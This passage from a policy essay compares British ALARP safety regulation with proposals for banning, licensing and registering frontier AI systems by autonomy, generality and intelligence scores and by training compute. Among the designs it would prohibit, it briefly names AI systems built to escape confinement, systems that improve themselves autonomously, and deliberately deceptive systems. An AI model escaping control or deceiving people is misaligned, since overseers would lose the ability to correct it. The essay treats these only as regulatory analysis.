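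Duties also become stricter within the middle region. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, an operator had to adopt a safety measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The most an operator had to spend rose from the value of the benefit near the bottom of the region towards a suggested ten times that value near the top. At 2008 values, a measure expected to prevent a tenth of a death was worth £165,000. An operator near the bottom would have to spend up to that much on it, and one near the top up to £1.65 million. An operator just below the unacceptable region therefore already has heavy duties, which makes the notch at the boundary smaller.

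HSE calls its upper limits guidelines and admits that they "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000 a year, a twentieth of the limit for workers. Most practical decisions therefore concern risks in the middle region.

That region can also expand. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found that ALARP sometimes led to demands for ever lower risks with negligible benefit. For example, the nuclear regulator's guidance tells inspectors that they need not press for improvements once a plant exposes members of the public to less than 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year. The regulator derived this figure from the one-in-a-million limit and the standard assumption that each sievert adds 5% to the risk of a fatal cancer. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, more than a hundred times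 as much. The figure was meant to tell inspectors when they could stop, but both they and the operators came to treat it as a target.

In its March 2026 response, the UK government kept the framework but agreed that the nuclear sector had gradually become too cautious. It announced an expert panel to define the framework's terms more clearly for that sector.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests the same structure for AI, with two thresholds. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable, and risk between the two is subject to ALARP. HSE's regions lie on a single scale, the yearly chance of death, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that AI companies mostly set thresholds for capability and use it as a proxy for risk. A law based on autonomy, generality and intelligence would also rely on a proxy, so its regions would reflect risk only as well as those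 properties predict harm.

### Why Aguirre mixes types of rule

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre separates AI that governments must prohibit from AI that they must manage. The prohibited category is mainly runaway development towards superintelligence. He wants its definition to be as crisp as possible because the ban has to be international. A company can escape a national ban by moving, and rival governments will keep to an agreement only if they can check that others do too. Computation suits such a definition because inspectors can count it.

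The managed category consists of powerful general systems, some of which already exist. Aguirre expects many grey areas and relies on strong institutions to deal with them. Individual countries can handle much of this work, so they don't all need to agree on what "highly autonomous" means. He concedes that a limit on computation, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption, so the rules based on the three properties have to cover that danger.

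This division is sensible because it bases the ban on the measurable quantity and leaves the disputed ones to officials and courts. However, the tiers for managed systems depend on how many properties are strong, which leaves little room for judgement once the scores are known.

### Where his layers leave a gap

Suppose a developer trains the near-miss agent, which scores 0.78 on all three properties, with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is half the compute cap, so the agent is not prohibited. It has no strong properties, so it falls into RT-0 and the developer has no duties under the tiers. Because the training run exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must register the run and report the computation used, but that figure reveals little about what the agent can do.

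Liability might cover the agent better than the precise count does, because its wording is vaguer. Aguirre's strict liability applies to systems that are "highly" autonomous, general and capable, and a court could decide that 0.78 is high enough. The agent is neither narrow nor passive, so the developer would probably claim the safe harbour for weak systems, which requires performance roughly below that of a human expert. A judge could also order a halt if the agent clearly endangered the public. Most of this protection would come only after the agent exists.

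The layers can also conflict. Under the computation safe harbour in Keep the Future Human, a just-over agent trained with only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could qualify for ordinary liability while still being in RT-3, which requires the strictest safety case. This could happen to more systems as developers learn to build capable ones with less computation.

### A buffer band below the ban

A band of light duties just below the ban could close the gap. A developer might have to notify the regulator before training or releasing any system expected to score at least 0.7 on all three properties. The near-miss and held-back agents would both be in the band. The regulator would learn about systems that a little more training could bring under the ban, and would see whether developers were clustering at 0.79.

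Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue for such margins in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. For example, if the red line is a model that can copy itself, they would set the threshold several levels earlier. They also recommend that small gains in a dangerous ability lead to more testing but not count as intolerable, because developers would otherwise have a reason not to look for them.

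Measurement error should determine the width of the band. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the just-over agent will measure at least 0.7 on all three properties 65% of the time, and at least 0.6 on all three 95% of the time. A band that starts at 0.6 would therefore seldom miss it, but would cover 5.6% of the cube, seven times as much as the ban.

Bands based on computation are easier to define. Aguirre's reporting line, at 10²⁵ FLOP, is a hundredth of his cap. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter treaty with a band of the same relative width. According to the *Summary* (2026) by their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the treaty would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴. A developer in the band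 would effectively need a licence, because it would have to get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors as well as report its code, data and estimated computation. The treaty's technical body could also pause the run. If training runs grew fivefold a year, a developer would take almost three years to cross a hundredfold band, which would give officials time to react.

Any band creates a new lower threshold that developers may try to stay under, and it increases the number of systems to supervise. But notification requires little effort, so developers have much less reason to avoid it than to avoid a ban.

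### Counting what a system could become

Aguirre's wording covers what a system "can easily be made to perform", so companies can't avoid the ban by leaving customers to add the autonomy. Read broadly, however, it also bans useful tools.

A regulator could make "easily" testable by giving testers a fixed budget, such as two engineers, four weeks and a set amount of computation. The most autonomous version they produced would determine the score. Raman and colleagues similarly recommend that testers add tools and fine-tune models in ways that users foreseeably would. In a note to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre adds that assessors should expect users of widely available models to remove any safeguard they can. The budget would still be arbitrary, and determined users might use more resources than the testers did.

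The wording works better in a law that has both a ban and licences. Suppose testers raise the passive expert adviser's autonomy from 0.30 to 0.85. With only a ban, the legislature has to either ignore this potential autonomy or prohibit the adviser. With both, it could use the adviser's autonomy as sold to decide whether the ban applies, and require a licence because of its potential autonomy. The licence might require the developer to keep the model on its own servers and block customers from connecting agent programs. A developer who publishes the model for anyone to download can't enforce these conditions, so for published models the ban should count potential autonomy too.

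Developers can also stay under the thresholds by splitting a system into parts. Aguirre's rules for counting computation already guard against this by including every calculation that could have changed an output, stopping only where a person has significantly changed the input. A legislature could likewise treat parts that work together as one system when scoring the three properties. In the earlier suite of ten single-field experts, each agent might score 0.85 for autonomy, 0.20 for generality and 0.95 for intelligence, for a product of 0.16. If the suite and its dispatcher were scored together, they might reach 0.85 for generality, which would put the suite in the triple intersection.

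Deciding where a system ends is difficult. Agents from different companies may exchange messages all day without forming a single product. If agents stopped counting as one system whenever a human was involved, an operator could evade the rules by paying someone to make token edits to every message. The developer of one part can't predict everything that customers will attach to it, so whoever operates the combined system should be responsible for having it assessed.

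### More triggers for the ban

A second trigger could ban any system whose three scores have a product above 0.6, which would cover the held-back agent despite its autonomy score. Its developer would then have to cut autonomy to 0.60 instead of 0.79. A passive adviser with perfect scores for generality and intelligence but an autonomy score of 0.30 would remain legal, because its product is 0.30.

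HSE has a second trigger for a similar reason. A chemical plant may pose only a small risk to each neighbour but be able to kill many of them at once. HSE therefore proposes to treat the risk of a major industrial site having an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if such an accident is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years, even if the risk to each individual is within the limits.

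The drawback of triggering the ban with a combined score is that a low score on one property can offset a high score on another. Disputes about the formula then become disputes about whether a product may exist.

A ceiling on a single property deals with systems that are dangerous without combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, such as an expert virology system. But a general ceiling on intelligence would also ban a superhuman chess program, so it makes more sense to apply ceilings only in named subjects, or to prohibit particular designs. Aguirre suggests forbidding systems that replicate and evolve, improve themselves autonomously, are built to escape confinement, or are deliberately deceptive. The drawback is that legislators have to anticipate every dangerous subject and design.

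### Revising the thresholds

All these lines need revision as AI changes. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the compute cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers can prove their systems safe. The treaty that MIRI summarises provides for a review conference every three years. Its technical body can update thresholds between conferences, because training runs that grow fivefold a year would become 125 times as large in that time. The body's head can make emergency changes that last up to 30 days without further approval.

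Frequent revision makes the law less predictable, which weakens one of the main arguments for a sharp cutoff. If a limit became stricter during a training run, a developer who started legally could end up with an illegal model. Applying new limits only to runs that have not begun would prevent this, but a developer who expected a stricter limit could rush to start.

Regulators can also revise thresholds without new evidence about danger. Britain's nuclear regulator lowered its radiation targets in 2006 to follow the industry's falling average doses, although estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. AI companies would more likely push for higher thresholds as more of their products reached the current ones. A legislature could guard against unsupported changes in either direction by requiring each revision to cite new evidence about harm or about the tests.

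### A sample hybrid

Consider a law with three rules, of which the strictest that applies to a system decides its duties:

- a ban if all three properties score at least 0.8;
- a licence if their product exceeds 0.4;
- registration if any property exceeds 0.9.

| System | Product | Highest score | Result | Aguirre's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor | 0.01 | 0.95 | Registration | RT-1 |
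| Driverless car | 0.13 | 0.90 | No duties | RT-1 |
| Passive expert adviser | 0.26 | 0.95 | Registration | RT-2 |
| Near-miss agent | 0.47 | 0.78 | Licence | RT-0 |
| Just-over agent | 0.53 | 0.81 | Ban | RT-3 |
| Held-back agent | 0.79 | 1.00 | Licence | RT-2 |

The near-miss agent is now one step below the just-over agent, instead of three as in Aguirre's tiers. The held-back agent needs a licence, while the adviser only has to register. The car narrowly avoids having to register because its highest score is exactly 0.90. This is arbitrary, but it matters little because registration is a light duty and road law still applies.

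In the cube of possible scores, the ban covers 0.8%, licences 5.8% and registration 22.2%, leaving 71.2% with no duties.

The licence requirement also catches many agents that the ban should catch but misses. With a standard deviation of 0.1 on each score, the ban catches the just-over agent only 16% of the time. Under the hybrid, the agent needs a licence in about another 72% of cases and escapes both rules in only about 12%.

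Developers would gain less from stopping just under the ban. The earlier system, which scores 0.95 on everything, would still become legal if its developer cut autonomy to 0.79. It would earn an income of 269, but it would now need a licence. Avoiding the licence as well would mean cutting autonomy to 0.44 and accepting an income of 234, which is worthwhile only if a licence costs at least 35 more than registration. With autonomy at 0.44, the product of the system's three scores would be 0.40, compared with 0.49 for a system just under all three of Aguirre's thresholds.

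The sample has two faults. First, it still bans the just-over agent but lets the held-back agent apply for a licence, even though the held-back agent has a much higher product. An official could refuse the licence, or the legislature could add the second trigger at 0.6. Second, a system with equal scores goes from having no duties to needing a licence when each score reaches about 0.74. Also requiring registration at a product of 0.25 would alert the regulator when each score reaches about 0.63.

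### Objections from simplicity and caution

Someone who wants a simple law would object that the sample uses three formulas, each of which gives lawyers something to dispute. The ban depends on the lowest score, the licence on the product of the scores and registration on the highest score. In another note to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes a simpler plan, *A Narrow Path*, which would send all frontier development through one international body and rely on categorical prohibitions. He endorses it too, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

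A legislature can meet part of this objection by putting only the ban in a treaty and leaving licences and registration to national law. British nuclear regulation supports a stronger version of the objection, since duties in a middle region can keep growing even when the written limits stay the same. As a remedy, the UK government's nuclear review proposed that regulators presume a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level needs no further reduction, unless there are strong and compelling reasons to think otherwise. The review considered a fixed safe harbour but preferred this presumption. An AI law could likewise have regulators presume that a registered system needs no licence.

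People more worried about catastrophe would object that the hybrid licenses systems it should prohibit. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The proposed treaty would set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 30 models had already exceeded ten times that by 2025. Aguirre warns against building a system first and deciding afterwards whether it is safe. By then the developer has spent a great deal on the system and wants to use it, and someone may leak or steal it.

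A hybrid can include much of this caution. The regulator could require the licence before training and refuse it unless the developer makes a convincing safety case. It could also use the upper end of an estimate's margin of error, as Raman and colleagues suggest for estimates of how much a model helps an attacker. The treaty has a monitored band and makes exceptions for some specialised training, such as for narrow medical purposes. It therefore differs from Aguirre's proposal more in where it puts the lines than in whether it combines a ban with graded duties.

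These adjustments would not satisfy someone who thinks a system scoring 0.78 on every property could cause an irreversible disaster. No licence based on tests with errors of 0.1 would reassure them, and the ban would have to start at a lower score. A ban starting at 0.7 would cover the near-miss, just-over and held-back agents.
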